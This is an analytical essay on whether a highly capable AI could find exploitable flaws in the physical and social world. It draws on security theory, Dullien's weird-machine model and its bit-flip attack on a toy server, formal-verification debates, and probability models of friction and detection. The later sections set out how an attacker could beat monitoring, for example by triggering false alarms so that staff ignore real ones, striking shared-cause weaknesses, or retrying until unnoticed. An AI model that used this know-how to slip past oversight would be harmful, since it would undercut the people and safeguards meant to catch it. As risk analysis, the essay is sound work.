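# The objection that the physical and social world has no specification to exploit

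## The objection and the argument it answers

Computer security means keeping a computer system doing what its owners want while other people try to make it do something else. Attackers mainly use exploits, which are deliberate uses of what a system actually does to get a result that its specification forbids or its designers did not intend. A specification is a written or implicit statement of what the system is supposed to do and never do. For example, a bank's website must never show one customer another customer's balance, so someone who gets a stranger's balance by sending the site a deliberately malformed request has an exploit.

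Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a very capable AI to treat the whole world this way, finding the equivalent of malformed requests in biology, human psychology, law and finance. A common objection is that the world, unlike the website, has no specification to violate, so an AI acting in it would instead run into delays, costs and people who react. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI could be is over which of these views is closer to the truth.

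### The security mindset

The worried picture comes from the security mindset, the habit of assuming that an intelligent adversary will search for any flaw. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrates it with a child's ant farm. The farm came without ants, but with a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post them to. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier was more interested in a flaw that involved no computer: the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

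Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supplied the arithmetic in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰) possible inputs make it misbehave. Only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is then bad, and a computer receiving a billion random inputs a second would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still find one, because they are not choosing inputs at random. Yudkowsky adds that any process that selects hard enough for some outcome, malicious or not, will push a system into states its designers never imagined, so the argument applies to AI as well as to human hackers.

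It also makes security harder than most engineering. Yudkowsky uses a distinction from logic to explain this in *AI safety mindset*. A bridge builder has to show that some design stands up, while a security designer has to show that some design survives every attack an opponent can think of. A thousand failed attacks do not prove that a design will survive them all. Small flaws also matter, because an attacker can combine them. Yudkowsky quotes an example from the computer scientist Ed Felten, in which companies sent email from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

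### From a habit to a forecast

So far this is advice to builders to presume that their designs are broken and try to break them. The advice can be sound even if most designs are fine, because presuming failure takes little effort and missing a real flaw can do great harm. The fragile-world view goes further and predicts that a good enough searcher will find flaws sufficient to bring down human civilisation, because every complex system has flaws, a better searcher finds more of them, and civilisation is a very complex system. On this view, a world is fragile if a capable agent could easily cause a catastrophe, and robust otherwise.

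The blog post *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* splits the fragile-world view into a claim about what is possible and a claim about what is tractable. It attributes to Yudkowsky the beliefs that most matter and energy can in principle take almost any arrangement, and that a superintelligence starting with access to present human technology could achieve any particular rearrangement fairly easily. People can accept the first belief and still reject the second. One commenter did so using the example of microchips, which the whole world wants but very few factories make, with only one factory for some processes. The example illustrates that building a factory takes more than knowing how to make its product.

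The post's author sides with Yudkowsky, but concedes that rigorous arguments for this intuition are hard to make about specific technologies. The author also notes an awkward feature of the debate, which is that the worried side can always answer a case against a particular route to disaster, however good, by saying that the AI does "something you didn't think of". That reply is somewhat credible in software, because attackers keep finding things nobody thought of. The objection is roughly about whether it is as credible when the target is a power grid or a parliament.

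There is also a case that the world is robust. *What can we learn from insecure domains?* lists systems that look hopelessly insecure: cryptocurrency, ordinary computers full of malware, and nuclear weapons. People of normal intelligence use the first two every day without losing everything, and the third has not ended civilisation. The post presents each as a challenge to anyone who believes the world is fragile. Some commenters credited ordinary safeguards, such as banks blocking and reversing fraudulent payments, careful owners keeping their cryptocurrency offline, and states watching one another's arsenals. Others doubted that the record was so reassuring. There have been close calls with nuclear war, and one commenter estimated that scammers took around a hundred billion dollars of pandemic relief money. The world may also have survived partly because its human attackers are limited.

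### The objection in numbered form

People have mostly made the objection in fragments, in forum threads and in passing. Put together, it comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. An exploit violates a set of rules or games it, where gaming means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.
2. The physical and social world has no such set of rules.
3. What the world has is friction (the time, cost, effort and access that each real-world step demands), redundancy (several parts able to do one job, so that a single failure does not stop it), slack (spare capacity or time that absorbs a disturbance), detection, and adaptive responders, meaning people and organisations that notice an abuse and change the rules or their own behaviour.
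4. So success at hacking software and simulators is weak evidence about what an AI could do to the world.

The argument has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that the physical and social world contains nothing to exploit, and that the word "exploit" doesn't apply outside formal systems. It rests almost entirely on premises 1 and 2. The weak version accepts that exploits exist but holds that they yield little and do not last, because somebody notices and responds. This version depends mainly on premise 3, and it reduces premise 2 to the claim that the world's rules are patchy and open to interpretation.

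A single real exploit against an institution refutes the strong version of the objection. The weak version is compatible with any number of small exploits, so its opponents have to show that some exploits are large, durable, or quick enough to do their damage before anyone responds. Someone can easily defend the weak version and then draw the strong version's conclusion.

### Schneier's wider definition

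Anyone who starts from Schneier's account of hacking will quickly reject premise 2. *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), his essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system, or, more briefly, as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He applies this to "any system of rules", including tax codes, frequent-flier programmes, Formula One and elections. For example, when a hockey player first curved the blade of a stick, shots became faster and more dangerous, and the rulebook didn't cover curved blades because nobody had thought of them.

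Schneier distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities, which are bugs that someone can deliberately trigger for advantage. The 2017 American tax law contained a typing error that classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This was only a bug, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. Technology companies exploited a vulnerability when they moved profits to tax havens through an arrangement of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries.

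Schneier's definition weakens the social half of premise 2 considerably, but the physical half much less. A hack in his sense needs designers with intentions, or at least norms to subvert, and a virus or a mountain range has neither. He extends the idea to the human brain, as a system that evolution "optimized" for life in small groups, though evolution has no intentions. He supports his broadest claim, that every system is hackable, with Kurt Gödel's theorem that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. This support is weak, because the theorem concerns formal systems able to express arithmetic, and Schneier offers the extension to everything else as a belief.

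The same essay also contains something close to the objection itself. Schneier argues that before an AI can begin to optimise, someone has to put all the rules of its environment into a form a computer can use. That is why most known cases of AI systems gaming their goals come from simulators. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to run to a distant finish line instead evolved to be very tall and fell across it. Most human systems are more ambiguous, which he counts as a near-term defence. Yet elsewhere he holds that systems based on flexible norms are *more* vulnerable than rigid ones, because they leave more room for interpretation. Perhaps ambiguity helps lawyers but hinders machines that need exact rules. If so, the defence was always temporary, and it has weakened since 2021, because today's general-purpose models take instructions in ordinary language and read statutes as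 readily as code.

### Is computer security a special case?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made a different objection to the use of the security mindset in a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky. Pope argued that most fields are not like computer security, because if the mindset were useful in many of them, many more people would have practised it and fewer would find it strange. He thought machine learning was especially unlike security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network and lose little performance, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a serious security flaw.

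Pope also stressed that AI training has no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not decay like this, because nothing in the training process is working against it.

Pope was writing about how to train an AI, so the critique bears on the objection only indirectly. If security is an unusual field, its lessons apply poorly elsewhere, which supports the step to conclusion 4. The replies disputed that security is unusual. *Security is Mathematics*, an earlier answer to Schneier's ant-farm column, had already denied that the mindset is unique to security, crediting universities with teaching people to question hidden assumptions for centuries. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed Pope to the example of childproofing. A parent who crawls around the kitchen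 looking for what a toddler could reach is doing adversarial search without formal rules, which also counts against premise 1.

The same commenter's main reply was that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system "is thinking back", and that an AI thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, but agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. They agreed more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both accepted that a hostile and capable AI would search for flaws. An objector can accept this too and still dispute whether searching the world for flaws would work as well as searching code does.

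### The demand for a demonstration

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, by the pseudonymous writer lc, describes how security professionals guard against imaginary flaws. "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration, and "GTFO" tells anyone without one to leave. A person who reports a flaw gets no credit, however persuasive the argument, until someone has made the attack work, preferably against a product in real use but at least against a toy program.

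The reasoning behind this norm bears directly on premise 3. According to lc, newcomers to hacking keep devising attacks that almost work. These attacks fail because the people who built the target anticipated attackers and chose small, tedious details to stop them that outsiders don't know about. Without demonstrations, researchers start "seeing ghosts", a chess term for imagining threats that are not on the board.

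An invented story in lc's post also shows the limits of the norm. In the 1980s, a partygoer warns the programmer of fingerd, a small network service, that its programming language makes memory errors easy to introduce. Without a demonstration, the two agree on a defence against an attack that could not have happened, and years later most of the internet goes down. In a second telling, the programmer insists on a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was mistaken, and returns with an attack that works. They then choose a defence against a real threat, but the internet still goes down because a better attacker invents another technique.

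Readers of the post have since argued over when the demand for a demonstration is fair. One useful suggestion was that it is fair when somebody asserts a particular flaw, but that the long history of broken software is enough to answer somebody who asserts that a system almost certainly has no serious flaws. Objectors can reply that no comparable history exists for the world as a whole. Their opponents can point out that cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15. A later reviewer of lc's post observed that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and proposed the gentler rule that people should either produce the demonstration or admit that they are unsure.

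The demand supports conclusion 4 by placing the burden of proof on those who expect the world to break. It does not contradict any of the numbered premises.

### Where the remaining replies aim

Some people challenge premise 1 because they think an exploit needs no rules. The essayist Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* groups hacking with heists, confidence tricks and stage magic. In each, someone ignores an abstraction (a simplified description that other people rely on, such as a lock, a file or a permission) and works on the parts beneath it. On this view, an exploit needs only a gap between the description and the mechanism. The security researcher Thomas Dullien's formal account of exploits is much stricter and more favorable to the objection.

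Critics of premise 3 question how much protection its safeguards provide. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that a password file protected by seven keys hidden in seven places is little safer than one protected by two, because anyone who can read the disk directly gets all the keys. If the world's redundancy is of this kind, counting the layers overstates the protection. When a commenter on the two-axes post suggested that people might notice an AI building unusual factories, another asked who, exactly, would notice or raise the alarm. Defenders of the weak version disagree with these critics. Some, for instance, grant that human minds have flaws but hold that anyone who exploits them gets only small effects.

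A last kind of reply is that even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is less important than it seems. Another commenter on *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* pointed out that dictators have taken over countries with ordinary human intelligence and no new technology. An AI might do the same without violating any specification. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are far less worried overall, also put more weight on how much power people give AI systems than on how clever those systems are.

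## What an exploit is, and what it needs from a specification

According to premise 1, an exploit violates or games a set of rules. Security people mostly use the word without defining it. The most careful definition is in Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). Dullien wrote the paper because people who build exploits had mostly passed their theory on without writing it down.

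### The intended machine and its emulator

Dullien begins with the intended machine, which is the program the developer meant to write. He treats it as a finite-state machine, which is a set of possible states and a table giving the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. A turnstile, for example, has two states (locked and unlocked) and two inputs (a coin and a push). Real programs can be described the same way because computers have finite memory, although their tables would be far too large to write out.

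The machine a developer intends does not exist as hardware, so the developer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. Dullien therefore regards every program as an emulator and asks where the emulation fails.

To answer that, he uses two mappings. The first goes from each state of the intended machine to all the computer states that can represent it. There are usually many, since the same three records could be stored in memory in any order. The second goes from a computer state back to the intended state it represents. It is undefined for the many computer states that represent no intended state.

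Dullien sorts the computer's states into three kinds. A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs in the middle of a legitimate step, for instance when the computer has stored a new password but not yet the secret that goes with it. This state always leads to the correct sane state, whatever anyone sends in the meantime. All other states are weird states.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault, or an error in copying the program can put the computer into a weird state. The program may keep running, applying steps written for valid states to a state that means nothing, and every new input sets off another such step. An attacker who picks the inputs is therefore programming a computer that nobody designed, and has to work out its instructions along the way. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine.

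Many malfunctions are harmless, so an exploit must also violate a security property, which is a statement about behaviour that is true of the intended machine and that the attacker wants to make false of the real program. An attacker exploits a program by steering it into a convenient sane state, moving it into a weird state, and then sending inputs that make it violate a security property.

### A server that keeps secrets

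Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If someone sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. If someone sends a password it already holds, along with any nonzero number, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. Otherwise it prints zero to signal an error.

The informal security property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this exact with a game.

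1. The attacker chooses an attack program, or a random mixture of them, that reads the server's outputs and sends it inputs.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random.
3. The attack program exchanges messages with the server for as long as the attacker likes.
4. The defender stores the pair.
5. The attack program starts again, and also runs for as long as the attacker likes.

The attacker wins if the server ever prints the defender's secret. The security property puts a limit on the chance of that:

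P(attacker wins) ≤ (m + n) / 2³²

Here m and n are the numbers of messages that the attack program sends before and after the defender stores the pair. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords, so the limit amounts to one guess per message. An attacker who sends a million messages has at most about a one in 4,300 chance of winning.

### One flipped bit

Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server at any moment, flip one bit of its memory, and resume it. Only seven protected cells, which stand for the processor's registers, can't be changed this way. Few real attackers can do this, but a server that resists such an attacker will also resist weaker ones. Dullien wrote and tested two versions of the server.

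One version keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record fills three memory cells with a password, a secret and the address of the next record, and the server looks for a password by following the addresses. The attacker first sends seven messages that store and withdraw pairs, which leaves one of the attacker's own records directly before the defender's in memory. The attacker then flips one bit in the address that leads to this record, so that it points one cell too far. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password, the address after it as a secret, and the defender's password as the address of the next record.

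The attacker knows the number that the server is wrongly treating as a password, and sends it. The server prints some junk and deletes the supposed record, which involves writing a new address, the number 12, into the record's last cell. That cell held the defender's password, so the password is now 12, which the attacker can predict. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret. The attack takes nine messages, and under the security property it should have had at most about a one in 480 million chance of succeeding.

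The other version keeps its pairs in a flat array, with passwords and secrets side by side and no addresses. A flipped bit can now do only five things: alter a password, alter a secret, make two passwords identical, turn a password into zero, or turn a secret into zero. Two of these produce weird states, but none of the five helps the attacker much. Dullien shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could do as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, mainly to fill and empty the array. The flip therefore helps no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which adds at most about 0.0000023 to the attacker's chance of success.

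The array is safer than the linked list because almost any contents are valid. Filling it with random numbers would produce a valid set of pairs about 99.7% of the time, and failures would usually come from two identical passwords. An address in a linked list is valid only if it points to the start of a record, so a tiny change to it makes the server read one kind of data as another. The list is more sophisticated, and a programmer might choose it to avoid searching through 5,000 entries every time.

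### What this does for premise 1

Dullien's account supports premise 1. He writes that when a security problem comes from a software flaw, "it is impossible to even define 'flaw'" without considering what a flawless version would have been. Without the intended machine, no computer state would be sane or weird, and there would be no security property to violate.

An objector can add that a security property must hold for the intended machine, so an exploit violates something that would be true of the ideal program. Nobody specified such a property for a river valley, so natural systems fall outside this definition, as they fall outside Schneier's.

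A rival definition also needs a standard of correct behaviour. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) bases that standard on the rules of the programming language instead of the programmer's idea of what the program should do. A compiler translates a program from that language into a form that the computer can run. An attack is an exploit if it makes the translated program do something that no surrounding code in the original language could make it do. In one of the paper's examples, a program should ask for a user's number and look up that user's record, but the translated version pastes whatever the user types into a database query. An attacker who types "0 OR true" gets everyone's records.

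Paykin and colleagues also found a gap in Dullien's definition. Suppose a faulty server swapped two users' secrets. Its memory would still hold a valid set of pairs, so it need not have entered a weird state, yet the intended machine has no step that swaps secrets. Their definition covers this case. Oddly, though, if an attacker tricks a program into printing a fixed password it contains, their definition does not count this as an exploit, because code in the original language could have printed the same word. The leak does the same damage whether or not a definition counts it as an exploit.

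Other parts of Dullien's account weaken the objection. He describes the intended machine behind real software as "only implicitly specified", and says that programmers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or doesn't exist. He gives this as a reason why programs end up in weird states. So it is wrong to contrast software with the world on the grounds that only software has a specification. Much of the software that attackers break into never had a written one, but its owners would have agreed, if asked, that strangers should not read their files. People have similar expectations of banks, hospitals and water companies.

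The attacker also relies on facts that the specification leaves out. The linked-list attack depended on records sitting next to each other, on the server reusing freed cells in a certain order, and on deletion changing a record's last cell. The intended machine has no memory cells, so its specification covers none of this. These facts are regularities, meaning dependable links between an input and a response, and an attacker can learn them by studying the program or watching it run.

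Paykin and colleagues describe a purer case in the programming language C. An array is a fixed-length row of memory cells, and the C standard explicitly leaves undefined what happens when a program reads past the end of one. A compiler could in principle do anything, but in practice the compiled program almost always reads whatever comes next in memory. This behavior is dependable enough that attackers have built many exploits on it, even though the specification doesn't guarantee it.

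Attackers can also exploit timing, another regularity of this kind. A program might check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. The language's rules do not cover how long this takes, but an attacker can infer from a longer wait that more characters were right. An attacker who already knows that the password has eight lower-case letters can find it this way in about 200 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion.

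### Two senses of "no specification"

"The world has no specification" can therefore mean two things. One is that there is no norm to violate, because nobody has decided, even tacitly, what must never happen. The other is that there is no regularity to use, because nothing an attacker does has a dependable effect. The strong version of the objection depends on the claim about regularities, but most of its plausibility comes from the claim about norms.

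The lack of a norm doesn't protect anyone. A snowy mountainside has no designer and no rules, yet ski resorts set off avalanches on purpose with explosives. If someone did this above an occupied village, it would be odd to say that they had exploited the mountain, but the village would still be buried.

A complete lack of regularity would make a system safe from manipulation. If a server's replies had nothing to do with its inputs, no attacker could steer it. Its owners couldn't use it either, because using a system also depends on its regularities. Only things that nobody can control, such as the weather a month from now, are safe in this way. Power grids, courts and vaccines are useful because they respond to people in fairly predictable ways.

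Objectors can reasonably reply that regularity comes in degrees. The server does the same thing every time, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of it, but nobody has a private copy of a central bank. If each step of a ten-step plan works 99.99% of the time, the plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, but if each step works only 90% of the time, the plan fails about two times in three. This could be a large difference between software and the world. But it concerns how reliably and easily each step can be carried out, so it belongs to premise 3 and supports only the weak version of the objection.

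### Does every abstraction leave a way round it?

In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Gwern argues that we should expect flaws wherever people rely on abstractions, because high-level properties do not exist at lower levels. Explaining "permission" in terms of bits eventually leads to bits that no longer express permission, just as explaining colour in terms of atoms leads to atoms with no colour. Gwern concludes that backdoors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", and applies this to locks and to guards who respond to a badge as well as to computers.

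The absence of a property at the lower level is not enough to create a backdoor. No single molecule of air has a pressure, yet nobody knows a series of nudges that would make all the air in a room gather in one corner. The property's absence shows only that no single part enforces it. A backdoor also requires a lower-level state in which the property fails, a way to reach that state with the moves the attacker has, and something to gain by reaching it.

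Dullien's flat array shows that a system can enter a weird state and still give an attacker almost nothing. None of the array's cells contains "permission", and one flipped bit is enough to put it into such a state. The attacker's small gain is hard to credit to careful engineering, because the array is the cruder of the two designs.

Gwern's conclusion works better as a rule of thumb about complicated systems. Dullien says that complexity favours the attacker, and that a program can become exploitable at much lower complexity than people expect. He lists errors in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache that much of the security community thought attackers couldn't use, until someone did. Errors like these justify assuming that a complicated system has some unintended uses, but we can't tell from that assumption how much someone could achieve with those uses or how much effort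 it would take.

Gwern's argument also partly supports the objection, because a backdoor bypasses an abstraction and so can exist only where somebody relies on that abstraction.

### Without a specification, nothing can be proved safe

Premise 2, if true, is awkward for anyone who finds it reassuring, because it would also rule out a mathematical proof of safety. Such a proof needs a specification, since it has to show that something in particular will never happen.

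*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for such proofs. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says. The hardest requirement is that the model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The paper also grades safety specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that captures everything humans might want in every situation).

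The best-known attack on this plan uses a claim very close to premise 2. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether the computer would short-circuit. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

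Biology looks harder still. Dickson thinks proving a new virus harmless would require simulating an entire human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps should hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps is about 90% reliable. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it is about 37% reliable. Using this bound requires knowing ε, which is hard for a part of the world that nobody understands well.

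Their most interesting answer is that the world's complexity would limit a dangerous AI too. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. So if such an AI is possible, an adequate world model should be possible as well.

I think this moves too fast, because planning an attack and proving safety require different models.

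A planner needs only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every route, as in Yudkowsky's contrast between bridge builders and security designers. In Dullien's example, the attacker had to understand about a dozen neighbouring memory cells, while the proof for the flat array had to cover every possible flip at every possible moment. If the world is only partly regular, that is a bigger problem for someone trying to prove safety than for the attacker.

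A later defence of the plan, Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be perfectly reliable, and a safety proof may need nothing more precise. For Dickson's virus, Ammann argues that scientists could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if one can, instead of simulating a body. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

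The idea reduces the modelling needed, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimated that proposals of this sort would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test also depends on someone having chosen the right thing to forbid. For example, a virus that destroyed wheat crops would pass it.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original plan, argued instead in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. Even if he is right about physics, physical laws describe only regularities, not which outcomes are unacceptable.

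Another commenter there showed that the missing norm can be hard to supply even in software. A programmer might prove that a program has no memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in someone else's database. To state that requirement, the programmer would need to know every way the rest of the internet can break.

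People are harder to specify than databases. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a cautious but reliable model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. Ammann had already conceded much of this in the post, writing that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and a better one for electrical grids and supply chains.

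Later work has also found that the specification is a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right grammar but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation can give false assurance. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) also argues that if a world model leaves out something important, an AI's behaviour can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic.

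Proofs have worked best where people can say exactly what they want. The British research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme based on these ideas. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully.

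The programme has now moved towards cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications because AI is progressing quickly and secure software is urgently needed. ARIA did not conclude that physical systems are impossible to specify, so the change does not settle the argument between Dickson and Ammann.

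## Friction, redundancy, slack, detection and human response

Both sides agree that the safeguards in premise 3 exist, but they disagree about how much those safeguards would hinder a capable attacker. The answer depends on details that both sides tend to leave out, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Friction and detection

Suppose an attacker has a plan with ten steps. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, somebody notices with probability d and stops the whole plan. Otherwise the attacker tries the same step again. The attacker may complete a step at the first attempt, after one unnoticed failure, after two, and so on. Adding these possibilities together gives:

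P(step) = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p + (1 − p)²(1 − d)²p + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The chance of completing all ten steps is P(step)¹⁰.

| Chance that an attempt works (p) | Chance that someone notices a failure (d) | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 42% |

With even odds at each attempt, the plan almost never works if people notice every failure, but it always works eventually if they notice none. In the last row, the attacker fails nine times in ten, but people notice only one failure in a hundred. This attacker is still more likely to succeed in the end than one who succeeds at nine attempts in ten but is stopped by a single failure.

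So friction protects mainly when somebody notices failure. A list of everything that could go wrong with an AI's plan is an argument about p, and it settles little without an estimate of d. The forum commenter who asked who exactly would raise the alarm about an AI's unusual factories was rightly asking about d.

The model assumes that the steps are independent, that p and d never change, and that the attacker has unlimited time. The last assumption matters most for physical plans. If p is 0.1 and nobody notices failures, the ten steps take 100 attempts on average, which is under two hours at a minute per attempt but more than eight years at a month per attempt. In eight years, the attacker may run out of money, or someone may change the locks for an unrelated reason. Friction can therefore protect a system without any detection if each attempt takes long enough, which is more likely when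 the attacker has to build a factory than when they have to guess a password.

The other assumptions can be wrong in ways that favor either the attacker or the defender. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises p, and they can rehearse on a copy of the target where nobody is watching. Defenders learn too. A guard who finds a scratched lock may not catch anyone, but will probably fit a better lock. Defenders may also notice successful steps. If each completed step had a 5% chance of being discovered, an attacker whose failures nobody noticed would finish about 60% of the time instead of always.

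Stopping a plan also doesn't necessarily stop the attacker. If the attacker in the second row can start again after each defeat, and the defenders learn nothing, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of ten campaigns works. An anonymous attacker on another continent can keep trying this way, unlike a burglar in prison.

Finally, detection depends on how staff respond to alarms as well as on the sensor. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, in a system where one event in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million events, it flags 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the staff start ignoring alarms, d falls far below 99%, and an attacker can encourage this by setting off false alarms.

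### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy forces an attacker to defeat several safeguards. Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against an explosion, and each fails once in 100 times that the plant needs it. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million times ((1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000).

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that all three share, such as a power cut. All three then fail together about once in a thousand times, because 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once. Here it makes the plant's safeguards a thousand times more likely to fail together than the first calculation suggested. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help.

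Yudkowsky's password file with seven hidden keys is an extreme case of safeguards that can fail from a shared cause. An attacker looks for shared causes on purpose, so the risk depends on how hard one is to trigger, not on the proportion of ordinary failures that have one. If cutting the power is easy, three safeguards that need mains electricity protect little better than one.

Extra layers can also add weaknesses. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that highly evolved systems are complex mainly because complexity makes them robust, but it can also make them fragile in new ways. For example, a backup pump that starts automatically needs a sensor and a controller, and an attacker can tamper with either.

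Redundancy works best when the parts differ. A town that takes its water from a river and from deep wells is less vulnerable to a pollutant than a town with three intakes on the same river.

### Slack

Slack gives people time to respond. A hospital with 100 beds can take 20 more patients when 80 beds are full, but only two more when 98 are full. If a water tower holds two days' supply, engineers have two days to mend a broken pump before the water runs out. To cause harm, an attacker has to keep the disruption going for longer than the reserve lasts, which gives people more chances to notice it.

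Slack looks like waste until somebody needs it, so managers are under constant pressure to cut it. An attacker can also use it up beforehand with a series of small disturbances.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems with little slack, in which trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, "tightly coupled". In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and full of complex interactions will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the operators don't have time to work out what is happening. His main example was nuclear power plants.

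### Why systems full of flaws keep running

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, agreed with the fragile-world view that every complex system has flaws, but gave a reason to doubt that finding them is enough to bring a system down. *How Systems Fail* (Cook, 2000) argues that complex systems always run with many flaws, and keep working because they have so much redundancy and because people make them work. No single flaw is enough to cause a disaster. The web edition, *How Complex Systems Fail*, adds that built-in safety measures block most failures early, and that operators usually block the rest.

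This is some of the best support for premise 3. It explains how a hospital can have faulty equipment, missing records and exhausted staff, and still treat most of its patients safely. Anyone who judged the hospital from a list of its flaws would expect far more disasters than it has.

But Cook also observes that accident investigations nearly always find earlier incidents that almost became catastrophes. A good safety record can therefore mean that people have been preventing disasters for years. An attacker who distracted, deceived or replaced those people would face a much weaker system.

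Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, give people overlapping duties, and let whoever sees a danger act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. In the step model, these habits raise d. They are expensive, so an ordinary water company may not have them.

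People can sometimes undo harm as well as prevent it. An exchange can cancel trades, for instance, and a court can look past the wording of a rule to its purpose, but no one can reverse an explosion.

### Do lessons from accidents apply to attackers?

Accidents happen by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a disaster requires five faults at once, and each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. All five coincide by chance one time in ten billion. An attacker who can cause the faults one by one, and make each last, needs only to complete five steps. If each attempt at a step works one time in ten, people notice one failure in a hundred, and the attacker keeps trying until noticed, the plan succeeds about 65% of the time.

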